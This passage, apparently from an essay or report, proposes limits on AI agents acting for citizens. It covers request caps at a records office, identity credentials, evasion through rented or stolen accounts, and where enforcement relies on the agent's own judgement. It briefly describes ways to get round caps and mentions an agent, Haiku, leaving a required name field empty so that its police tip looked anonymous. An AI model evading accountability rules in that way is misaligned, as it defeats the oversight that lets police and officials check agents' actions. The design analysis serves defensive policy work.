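The office has to keep the count in one place, because if five servers counted separately, the person could send 50 requests. The server also has to check the count and raise it in a single step. Otherwise, if 1,000 agents sent requests at the same moment, several requests could be checked against a count of nine and all get through.

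The person then has to divide ten requests among 1,000 agents. The first ten agents might use up the month's allowance on trivia within a minute of the month starting, leaving none for an urgent question on the 20th. One agent could manage the allowance and decide which requests are worth submitting. The office could help by letting people withdraw a request that nobody has started on and submit another in its place.

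A cap of this kind would have worked against the forty thousand letters, since they all went to one council. It would not have helped the 600 plumbers, because each received only one message. Somebody on the sending side would have to count the messages, such as the email company, the firm that supplies the agent, or a website through which people ask for quotes. A dishonest sender could avoid all three by running an agent at home with its own mail server.

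### What a cap costs

Counting by person means recognising the same person each time. If every service used the same code for a person, a landlord's website and a benefits office could compare records and learn a good deal about a tenant. The usual remedy is for the identity provider to give each service a different code for the same person, which OpenID Connect allows. The records office can then count to ten for each visitor without matching its visitors to another service's. The provider may still know which services each person has used, so people have to trust it or use a system designed to keep it from finding out.

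South and colleagues also discuss credentials that prove someone is a real person. If these also stopped one person from posing as several, a records office could count each person's requests without learning any names. This would suit a journalist who doesn't want an agency to know who is asking about its contracts.

Some people couldn't get the credential because they have no passport, smartphone or fixed address. The office could exempt requests that people write and send themselves, on paper or at a counter. This would lose little protection, since no one can write 10,000 requests by hand in a month. People who handle someone else's affairs should use that person's allowance for that person's requests. A daughter who helps her parents, for example, would need a credential for each parent that names both the parent and her.

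A low cap also blocks honest people. Someone investigating a relative's death in hospital might need 15 documents in the first month and none afterwards. An annual allowance of 120 would suit them better than ten a month, but it would also allow 120 requests in one day.

People would mostly evade the cap by using other people's accounts. To get 10,000 requests accepted, the person with 1,000 agents would need the allowances of 999 other people. At $5 each, these would cost $4,995 a month. A company could afford that, but most people with a grudge could not. Any of the 999 might also tell the office about the arrangement. The cap can't make flooding impossible, but it means the sender has to recruit more people instead of just running more copies of an agent.

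Stolen accounts would be cheaper than rented ones, and the victims might not discover the theft until an office refused their own requests. The office could look for accounts that send similar requests, but a genuine campaign in which hundreds of neighbours copy the same letter would look much the same. Asking a few of the account holders whether they had sent the requests would be safer than blocking all the accounts.

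### What is left to the agent's judgement

The three methods cover different parts of the citizen limit. The last row of the table applies only if the limit includes a total.

| Part of the limit | Training | Credentials | Software design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public powers | The model usually declines | Let an official system recognise agents that identify themselves | The system accepts the act only from a human official |
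| Only acts that someone has asked for | Helps the model to interpret a vague request | Show others what the principal permitted | Rejects requests outside the permission |
| Nothing that is illegal for everyone | Covers any crime the model recognises | Help to find the person responsible | Blocks crimes that the form of the request gives away |
| A total for each person | Little use, as one copy may not know what the others have sent | Show which agents have the same principal | Counts requests and refuses the excess |

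The ban on public powers is the easiest part to enforce from outside, because a well-built official system can enforce it without the agent's cooperation. A limit on each person's total acts is the next easiest, provided that the acts pass through a service that counts them.

The ban on ordinary illegality relies most on the agent, because whether an action is lawful often depends on facts that the receiving computer doesn't have. Suppose a homeowner's agent files an insurance claim for a leaking roof. The insurer's server can confirm the policy, the homeowner's permission and the number of earlier claims, but not whether the leak began in Tuesday's storm, which the policy covers, or in March, when the homeowner first complained about it to a neighbour. If the homeowner has told the agent about the leak in March and asks it to write "Tuesday", the agent may be the only one in a position to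 refuse. An assessor might discover the truth a week later, but an insurer won't send one for every small claim.

An agent given vague instructions has to use some judgement, even when everyone is honest. A credential that permits "whatever is needed to arrange the move" might cover cancelling the old internet contract. It might perhaps also cover selling the piano, but a sensible agent would ask before doing that.

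An organisation can check some of these judgements afterwards. The insurer could investigate one claim in fifty and hold the homeowner responsible for a false one. The Philadelphia police could require every tip from an agent to name a person who will answer questions about it, while letting people who write their own tips stay anonymous. This rule would make honest agents easier to check, but an agent that ignored it could still leave the name field empty, as Haiku did, and its tip would look like an anonymous one from a frightened witness.
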